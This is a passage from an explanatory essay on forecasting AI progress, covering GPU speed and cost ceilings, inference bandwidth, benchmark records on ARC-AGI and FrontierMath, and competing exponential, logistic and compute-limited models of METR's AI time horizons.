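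The history of GPUs already rules out the last column. Its gains in FLOP/s get smaller every year, but those of real GPUs have grown. With a doubling time of 2.69 years, the best GPUs gained more operations per second in each 2.69 years than in their whole previous history. Extended backwards, the column's curve reaches a speed of zero about nine months before today. Even with a half-life of 50 years, it reaches zero less than eight years before today.

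Measuring the gap in orders of magnitude works better, but the resulting curve still doesn't match past GPU speeds. For ten years ago, it gives 10^11 operations per second, while the trend for the best GPUs gives about 7.6×10^12. On a logarithmic scale, GPU speed rose in nearly a straight line from 2006 to 2021. Epoch AI tried curved trends for the features of GPUs and found that none fitted noticeably better than a straight line. Lengthening the half-life to 10.5 years makes the shrinking-gap curve pass through both ends of a 15-year trend, but it lowers the forecast for 5 years from now to 1.9×10^14.

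Support for the shrinking gap therefore has to come from something other than past speeds. For example, the rising cost of developing each new generation of transistors could be a reason to expect that progress might slow well before the ceiling. Without such evidence, steady doubling with an uncertain stopping point is the better forecast for single-precision speed. But this forecast also assumes that manufacturers still want to increase that speed, and for AI chips they largely don't. Nvidia's H100 performs 67 trillion single-precision operations per second, and its successor, the B200, performs about 75 trillion.

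### Performance per dollar

Buyers care more about computation per dollar than about the speed of one chip. Epoch AI cites a 2020 estimate by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that the price of computation would level off after falling by about six orders of magnitude. If computation per dollar on GPUs doubles every 2.46 years, the price had fallen by about 0.6 orders of magnitude by the end of 2025, leaving 5.4. The table shows how much this limit matters.

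| Assumption | Gain after 5 years | Gain after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 49% a year, no ceiling | 7.3-fold | 2,900-fold |
| 49% a year at first, gap of 5.4 orders of magnitude shrinks at a constant rate | 6.3-fold | 360-fold |
| Doubling every 2.46 years, no ceiling | 4.1-fold | 280-fold |

Over five years, the growth rate matters more than the ceiling. Epoch AI's confidence interval for the recent rate, 36% to 66% a year, by itself gives a gain of anywhere from 4.7-fold to 12.6-fold. Over twenty years, the ceiling reduces the gain in the first row by seven-eighths, even though performance per dollar would still be less than halfway to the ceiling on a logarithmic scale.

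Forecasters should not use the lower-looking target in *Predicting GPU Performance*. The paper converts its speed ceiling into 10^22 to 10^23 operations per dollar, assuming that a GPU lasts three years. But a GPU running at 10^14 operations per second performs about 10^22 operations in total over three years, so the calculation seems not to have divided by the GPU's price. For a $2,000 GPU, the corrected range is roughly 5×10^18 to 5×10^19 operations per dollar.

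### Ways around the ceiling

The single-precision ceiling applies to one kind of arithmetic on one kind of chip. AI models can work with less precise numbers, so developers have moved from 32-bit numbers to 16, 8 and now 4 bits. The B200 is 120 times as fast at 4-bit arithmetic as at 32-bit. If speed doubled each time the numbers halved in length, the gain would be 8-fold. The other factor of 15 comes from circuits that Nvidia designed solely to multiply matrices, which is most of the computation in an AI model. Nvidia expects its Vera Rubin platform to perform 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, more than five times as many as the B200.

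Such gains are limited because numbers can't be shorter than one bit. Going down from 4 bits leaves at most two halvings, and models may lose accuracy before that. Headline figures also mix different kinds of arithmetic. The RTX 4090 performs 83 trillion general-purpose operations per second, but its advertised speed is up to 1,321 trillion for 8-bit multiplication when half the numbers are zeros that the chip can skip. A forecaster who used both figures in one series could mistake this 16-fold difference for an improvement in hardware.

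Packaging is another way around the ceiling. Manufacturers can join or stack several pieces of silicon, so that a "chip" contains more transistors than one piece could hold. Stacking memory close to the processor also shortens the wires data must travel along. Heat limits the gains, because layers in the middle of a stack are hard to cool and many of their transistors may have to stay off. Cheaper manufacturing can also raise performance per dollar after speed levels off, as factories pay off their equipment and waste fewer chips.

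Most of the growth in total computing power comes from buying more chips. Epoch AI studied more than 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025 and found that the performance of the leading ones grew 2.5-fold a year, while their hardware cost and power use doubled each year. Performance per dollar therefore rose only about 25% a year, and higher spending accounted for the rest of the growth. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports the same 2.5-fold annual growth since 2024 in the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter. Physics doesn't limit the number of chips, but ten more years of doubling would multiply the largest computer's cost and power use by about 1,000. Forecasts of computing power in the 2030s therefore depend more on budgets and electricity supply than on transistor size.

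### What FLOP/s leaves out

Peak FLOP/s is the speed of a chip that never waits for data, but chips often wait during inference, when people use a finished model. Schreiber, writing for the AI company Aleph Alpha, divides inference into two stages. Arithmetic is usually the bottleneck while the model reads the prompt. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves from memory to the processor, is the bottleneck while the model writes the answer.

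A model with 70 billion parameters, stored in 8 bits each, takes up 70 gigabytes. The chip has to read every parameter to write one token for a single user. Nvidia's H200 has a bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second, so each read takes about 15 milliseconds, which limits the user to about 69 tokens per second. The chip does the arithmetic for each token, about 140 billion operations, in less than a tenth of a millisecond, so doubling its FLOP/s would make almost no difference to this user. When the chip serves many users at once, it can read the parameters once to write a token for each of them, but each user's conversation also takes up memory, which the chip has to read again for every token.

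Comparing Nvidia's H100 and H200 shows the effect of improving memory alone, because the H200 has the same processor and FLOP/s but more and faster memory. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* reports that the H200 generates text up to 1.9 times as fast as the H100 with one large model. Its memory bandwidth is only 43% higher, so part of the gain probably came from the extra capacity, which lets the chip serve more users at once.

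Memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic. According to the survey that Longterm Wiki summarises, bandwidth doubles every 4.1 years and capacity about every 4. Over ten years, FLOP/s would grow 20-fold but bandwidth only fivefold. Forecasts based on FLOP/s alone will tend to overstate progress in inference if that difference continues.

In November 2026 Epoch AI published an alternative, the Inference Performance Index. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips by memory and the links between chips as well as by FLOP/s. The index estimates how many requests a chip can handle at once from AI agents, which work through tasks in many steps. Each request adds about 1,000 new tokens to 262,000 tokens of earlier text in memory, according to the Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Nvidia's GB300 scores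 8 times as high as the H200, a much bigger advantage than it has in peak 8-bit speed.

In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li (2026) applied the new measure to all AI chips sold so far and found that total inference capacity grew 4.6-fold (90% interval 4.2 to 5.1) between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while peak 8-bit speed grew 2.6-fold. FLOP/s understated progress in this period because the Blackwell generation of chips, which includes the GB300, improved memory and chip-to-chip links as well as arithmetic. In mid-2026, Blackwell chips made up half of the world's peak computing power but 73% of its inference capacity.

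The index is calculated rather than measured. When Epoch AI checked it with the model Kimi K3, the GB300's actual output was about half the calculated figure. The workload also has a large effect. NVIDIA claims that the GB300 can serve up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200 in a test where requests average about 27,000 tokens. Because a GB300 draws more power than an H200, its advantage per chip would be even larger, whereas it is 8 times in Epoch AI's index.

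Even for a fixed system, total output depends on how fast each user wants a reply. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports that Vera Rubin hardware produced about 48,900 tokens per second when handling 1,536 requests at a time, or 32 per user, and about 800 when handling five, or 161 per user. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) models this trade-off between cost per token and speed per user. A forecast of inference performance should therefore use the same language model, text length and minimum speed per user for every chip in the series.

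The index is too new for a long frontier series. Epoch AI's model puts the next platform, VR200, at 2.2 times the GB300, which was 8 times the H200. These two steps are too few to fit a shrinking gap, especially since the move to Blackwell was unusually large. The step fell from 0.90 to 0.34 orders of magnitude, and if later steps shrank by the same ratio, they would add up to 0.21 orders of magnitude, a ceiling only 1.6 times above the VR200. There is support for a more modest forecast, that total inference capacity will grow more slowly. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, and if sales keep growing at that pace, growth in the total will fall from 4.6-fold a year towards 3.3-fold.

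## Applying the model to AI capability

On a benchmark scored out of 100%, the gap is the difference between the record score and 100%. The time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index have no maximum, so a forecaster must choose a target to measure the gap.

### ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. The best AI score rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 95.0% in September 2026. The latest figure comes from OpenAI's own results table in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

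| Date | Record (%) | Gap from 100 | Half-life since previous row (months) | Log-odds | Rise in log-odds per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 3.0 | 97.0 | | −3.48 | |
| February 2026 | 84.6 | 15.4 | 3.4 | 1.70 | 0.58 |
| July 2026 | 92.5 | 7.5 | 4.8 | 2.51 | 0.16 |
| September 2026 | 95.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 | 2.94 | 0.22 |

The half-lives look fairly steady. A shrinking-gap curve drawn through the first two records predicts 94.5% for July and 96.3% for September, both within about 2 points of the actual scores. A logistic curve through the same records predicts 99.0% and 99.7%, 6.5 and 4.7 points too high. If faulty puzzles limit scores to 96%, the logistic's errors shrink to 2.9 and 0.8 points, so its failure here depends partly on the assumption that scores can reach 100%.

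The shrinking-gap curve fails when extended backwards. It reaches a score of zero less than five days before the first record, and it gives −46% two months before that record. AI systems had existed for years by then, and their gap could not have exceeded 100 points. The fraction of the gap that closed each month must therefore have risen from almost nothing to an average of about 18% between May 2025 and February 2026. That average doesn't show whether the score rose slowly at first and then steeply within those nine months.

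The gap between the record and its ceiling may have shrunk exponentially from February 2026, with an average half-life of 4.3 months, but three scores are weak evidence. If the July score had been one point higher, the last two half-lives would be 4.0 and 5.3 months instead of 4.8 and 3.4, and progress would seem to be slowing down instead of speeding up. A logistic curve this close to its ceiling would also look much the same.

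People average about 60% on ARC-AGI-2. AI systems passed that level between the first two records and were almost 25 points above it by February. A forecaster who used 60% as the limit in May 2025 would have measured a gap of 57 points and ruled out every later score in the table.

### ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath Tier 4

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the earlier static puzzles with interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a best AI score of 0.50% when the test was released in March. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September.

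The shrinking-gap model fits these scores poorly. The gap's half-life was 7.8 months up to July and 1.5 months after it, whereas the log-odds rose almost linearly, by 1.11 a month and then by 1.01. In late July, a shrinking-gap curve through the first two scores would have predicted 38% for 3 September, an error of 25 points. A logistic curve would have predicted 66%, an error of 3 points. Three scores are a short series, but the difference between these errors is large enough to favour the logistic for this period.

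The September score depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which ARC Prize treats as the like-for-like comparison. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with another harness that uses OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. Adding that score to the series would give a half-life of about four days.

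Tier 4 is the hardest part of the FrontierMath benchmark. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score in July 2025 was about 5% on the original 50 problems. Epoch AI published a corrected set of 43 problems in June 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on it in September. If the two scores were comparable, the gap to 100% would have a half-life of 2.6 months.

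The change of problems probably affected the starting gap little, since it was close to 100 points either way. The final gap is a bigger difficulty because it consists of a single problem. GPT-6 Astra later solved that problem, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The gap is now zero, so its logarithm is undefined and no further record can help identify the curve.

### Steady ability and S-shaped scores

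Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses the S-shaped relation between ability and score that Ho and colleagues fitted to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

The log-odds of a model's score on a benchmark are α(C − D), where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how steeply scores rise with ability. If C rises by the same amount every year, the log-odds rise in a straight line, as they roughly did on ARC-AGI-3. The equation doesn't explain why the rise on ARC-AGI-2 slowed to about a third of its earlier pace. That benchmark may have a ceiling below 100%, or its last puzzles may need something that the others don't.

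The ability of the best models rose almost linearly, by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The fit doesn't use dates, so it did not force ability to rise steadily.

Ho and colleagues tested the straight line by fitting it to models released before September 2024 and checking its forecast for the following year. It slightly underestimated progress. They chose that cut-off because it was unfavourable to the line. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, that month. Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering, and every later model that raised the frontier in their data was of this kind. A small error across such a change is a good result for a two-parameter formula, though it is only one test.

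They also looked for a change of pace and found one in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. The finding is suggestive at best, because the same detector raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average on simulated data with no acceleration.

The published index uses larger units. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the recent trend at about 15 points a year, using data up to December 2025. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so the trend gives about 166 for September 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167.

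Suppose a forecaster had set a milestone of 180 points on this index. The best model was 30 points short in August 2025 and 13 points short in September 2026. At a steady speed, it would reach the milestone in about ten more months. A shrinking-gap curve through the same two values would still be about 7 points short by then and would never reach 180. There is no sign of such a slowdown in the record.

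### How METR fits time horizons

METR models the chance that an AI system completes a task as

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time skilled people need for the task, h is the system's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The horizon for 80% success is h·(1/4)^(1/β), or a quarter of h when β is 1.

The study *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* used 170 tasks that take people from one second to 30 hours. The human timings came from more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. Each AI system tried each task about eight times. METR fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling every 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240 days).

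METR chose an exponential because it fitted very well with only two parameters, explaining at least 96% of the variation in the logarithm. Straight-line growth in hours and hyperbolic growth both fitted poorly. METR rejected the more flexible curves because a dozen frontier models were too few to support extra parameters. It objected to the logistic because the early part of that curve looks just like an exponential. Without any sign of levelling off, METR argued, nobody could predict whether or when a plateau would come.

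A forecast from this line depends far more on the line's slope than on its level. In METR's example, a system with a 39-minute horizon and a doubling time of 218 days is about 4.8 years away from a one-month horizon, which METR counts as 167 working hours. A true horizon half as long would add 0.6 years to the forecast, while a doubling time twice as long would add 4.8 years.

The slope is also the disputed part. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses a revised set of tasks, gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days since 2019.

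### A logistic fitted to minutes

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that a plateau fits METR's data as well as continued growth does. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Its inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. The mean squared error was 27.37 for the logistic and 339.93 for METR's exponential, equivalent to root-mean-square errors of about 5 and 18 minutes.

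That comparison favours the logistic because Ge and colleagues minimised errors in minutes, while METR minimised errors in the logarithm of minutes. Suppose a curve gives GPT-2 a horizon of 20 seconds instead of 2, and a later model 165 minutes instead of 150. The GPT-2 figure is ten times too high but off by only 0.3 minutes. The later model's figure is 10% too high but off by 15 minutes, so its squared error is 2,500 times as large. In logarithms, the squared error for GPT-2 is nearly 600 times the one for the later model.

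A fit in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models, and the first five years of data barely affect it. A fit in logarithms gives equal weight to equal percentage errors, which makes more sense for a quantity that has grown more than a thousandfold. But someone who cares only about the next few hours of horizon could reasonably give the recent models more weight.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call the comparison unfair because the two curves minimise different errors, and they note that they measured fit on the same data they used for fitting. They aimed to offer a plausible alternative and to show how fragile the exponential forecast is.

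Other work supports the narrower claim about fragility. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* describes a joint model of task results and growth over time, fitted with several growth curves. The curves give similar estimates for the past but very different forecasts, and their scores for predicting left-out data are very close.

### The plateau and the later measurements

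Ge and colleagues don't state where their logistic curve levels off, but a logistic curve's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point, which they put at 6 June 2025. Seven weeks before that date, OpenAI released o3, which had a horizon of about 110 minutes. If the curve was also near 110 minutes at the inflection point, its ceiling is about 220 minutes, or 3 hours 40 minutes. An error of 20 minutes in the inflection-point value would move the ceiling by 40 minutes.

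METR (2026) puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes, more than three times this ceiling. Anthropic released that model in February 2026, the same month Ge and colleagues published their paper. METR's tracker later listed a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, and METR doubts its measurements beyond 16 hours.

The comparison isn't exact, because the later values come from the revised suite of about 230 tasks. They are also very uncertain, mainly because of the choice of tasks. No task is longer than 30 hours, so the strongest models are near the limit of what the suite can measure.

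Small choices can have large effects on the estimated horizon. Without the publicly available tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 falls to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model did so well on five public problems in machine-learning research. METR asked Anthropic about these problems, and Anthropic said it hadn't trained on any of them.

Failures on easy tasks can make a model's estimated horizon longer. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. The occasional failure on a very short task had made the original fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers the recent horizons by up to 35%.

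Errors in the human completion times could matter as much. Researchers had to estimate the length of many of the longest tasks because they had no timings from people who completed them, and only about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true value. METR's rough correction would cut the horizons of frontier models by about 30%, though the cut could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 60%.

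Even so, a ceiling of 3 hours 40 minutes looks wrong. The private tasks alone give a horizon nearly twice as long. Also applying the largest reduction from the alternative curves would still leave about 4 hours 40 minutes. That ceiling could be right only if several errors all overstated the horizon, or if the revised suite had greatly inflated every horizon.

This result counts against the single logistic. Ge and colleagues also proposed a second model, in which the horizon is a product:

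horizon = base ability × (1 + gain from reasoning)

Base ability and the gain from reasoning each follow their own logistic curve, up to scaling constants. Base ability comes from larger models and more data, and its inflection point is 21 November 2024. The inflection point for the gain from reasoning is 6 June 2026. One can keep their product growing while the other levels off, so the product can look exponential for years. The model's forecasts stay close to METR's original exponential until about July 2026 and then flatten.

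The measurements from early 2026 hardly test that flattening, but they do suggest that the second model's forecasts for the period before it were too low. Doubling every seven months from o3's 110 minutes gives about five hours by February 2026, less than half the value for Claude Opus 4.6. But the model's main prediction concerns systems released after mid-2026, and METR needs longer tasks to measure those properly.

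Ge and colleagues also proved that in a simplified version of the model, which multiplies several identical logistics with evenly spaced inflection points, growth starts out exponential, slows each time one component passes its inflection point, and stops after the last. The product model can account for the shortening of METR's doubling time after 2024 by adding reasoning as a new component, but every such addition makes a plateau harder to predict, since nobody knows when the next component will arrive.

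### The case for faster-than-exponential growth

AI 2027, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. In its supplement *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when AI would outperform the best engineers at coding for AI research. One of their two methods extends the trend in METR's horizons. Lifland gave a 45% chance to a constant doubling time, 45% to doublings that each take 10% less time than the one before, and 10% to doublings that each take 10% more. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%.

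The forecast starts from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months in March 2025. The table shows what each assumption implies from that starting point, excluding any speed-up from AI doing AI research.

| Time per doubling | 80% horizon of one month (167 hours) | 80% horizon of ten work-years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less each time | July 2027 | April 2028 |
| Constant | September 2028 | April 2031 |
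| 10% more each time | August 2030 | February 2039 |

If doubling times shrink, infinitely many doublings fit into 4.5/0.1, or 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028. The first three doublings take 12.2 months instead of 13.5. That difference is far too small to detect in METR's data, so the assumption has a large effect on the forecast long before anyone can check it.

Lifland and Jurkovic gave two reasons to expect time horizons to grow faster than exponentially. Horizons had doubled about every 3.5 months since 2024, compared with every 7 months over the whole period. And for people, the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks, because someone who can plan a month of work already has most of the skills needed to plan two. METR adds in its study that an AI able to do everything human experts can would have an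 infinite horizon, so growth would have to become faster than exponential before such a system arrived.

Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, thinks a forecaster should give no more than about 5% weight to a faster-than-exponential curve fitted to the existing measurements. His main argument is that the recent speed-up came when developers had just begun training reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed. They started with little computing power for this, so they could increase it very quickly. Once reinforcement learning costs nearly as much as older training methods, spending on it can grow only as fast as spending on them, and the trend should fall back towards the long-run rate.

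Hilton also doubts that long projects stop getting harder. A project of ten million human-years requires the extra work of combining ten million-year projects. A system that succeeds at 99% of million-year tasks should therefore succeed at a smaller share of ten-million-year tasks, so its horizon would be finite. He still expects faster-than-exponential growth eventually, once AI speeds up AI research.

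One of the forecast's authors replied that the historical data hardly distinguish the two curves and that the case for acceleration is mainly conceptual. The author found it very hard to believe that raising the horizon from one million years to ten million would take as much effective compute as raising it from one hour to ten. The main disagreement is about tasks nobody has ever done, so neither side can point to measurements. METR notes that its tasks don't include working with a person over several exchanges, so even the meaning of a three-year horizon is unclear.

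Hilton recommends forecasting n years ahead by fitting an exponential to roughly the last n years of data, with wide error bars on the slope. If each doubling had taken 10% less time than the one before, the doubling time would have fallen to about 3.1 months by May 2026. That month, the UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). This estimate doesn't support an acceleration, although it averages over past data and so would lag behind a real one.

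Hilton has since become less certain because of AI's progress in mathematics. He quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI, who observed that the problems AI could solve had gone from ones that take a mathematician seconds to ones that take about 100 minutes, growing tenfold each year. Brown therefore expected AI to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, in 2028 at the earliest. OpenAI claimed a solution to one in September 2026.

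Hilton says a careful study that confirmed the break in trend would be substantial evidence against his argument. A single success isn't enough to confirm it, because a 50% horizon also depends on how many problems of similar difficulty the system failed to solve. Laboratories announce solutions more readily than failures, and a problem that is hard for people may suit an AI unusually well.

Lifland and Jurkovic have also revised their forecast. Lifland's median from the time-horizon method moved from 2027 in the April 2025 version to 2029 in the May update. They later found that a programming error had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research in the meantime, which affected the median by about nine months.

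### If compute growth slows

A forecast of slower progress needs a mechanism too. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive one from computing power. They assume that the horizon depends on effective compute, A·C, where C is training compute and A is the gain from better algorithms. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, so A depends on experimental compute E:

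dA/dt ∝ A^(1−b)·E^λ

The constant b measures how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. The growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ/A^b, so it can stay constant only if A^b grows as fast as E^λ. Algorithms therefore end up improving at λ/b times the growth rate of experimental compute.

Total compute and the time horizon both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. Together with the equations, this implies that the growth rate of the horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute doubles the horizon's doubling time.

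Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's projections of its computing budget, in which growth slows from about 2028. With this slowdown, a one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success it arrives seven years later than the simple trend implies. More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the growth towards them happens after the slowdown begins.

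As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose algorithms are nearly the same across sizes. After accounting for baseline differences between families and between benchmarks, a single slope between log compute and log horizon explained 91% of the remaining variation, though the horizons levelled off somewhat for the largest models. Most of those horizons were estimates from benchmark scores. Whitfill and colleagues describe the evidence as consistent with their theory but not decisive.

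The most disputable assumption is that computing power, not labour, limits research. This rules out a future in which AI researchers improve AI software ever faster on a fixed stock of chips. If human staff also matter but their number grows independently of compute, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, but automated researchers could change the result much more.

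The 2033 date for a one-month horizon already looks late. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes is 3.8 doublings short of a month. At the old pace of seven months per doubling, the horizon would reach a month in spring 2028, or in autumn 2028 if we start from the lower figure of 7 hours 11 minutes. Compute growth would have only just begun to slow by then. The forecast for 80% success is harder to dismiss, because that horizon is much shorter and more of its growth would come after 2028.

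A slowdown in compute growth could also produce a shrinking gap, but in the logarithm of the horizon. Suppose the horizon doubles every seven months at first and its growth rate then falls by 20% a year. The remaining doublings add up to about 7.7, so the horizon follows a Gompertz curve and levels off at roughly 200 times its starting value. From 12 hours, that is about 2,500 hours, or a little over a year of full-time work. The ceiling depends heavily on how fast growth in computing power fades. If the growth rate fell by 10% a year instead, the horizon would level off at about 80,000 times its starting value.
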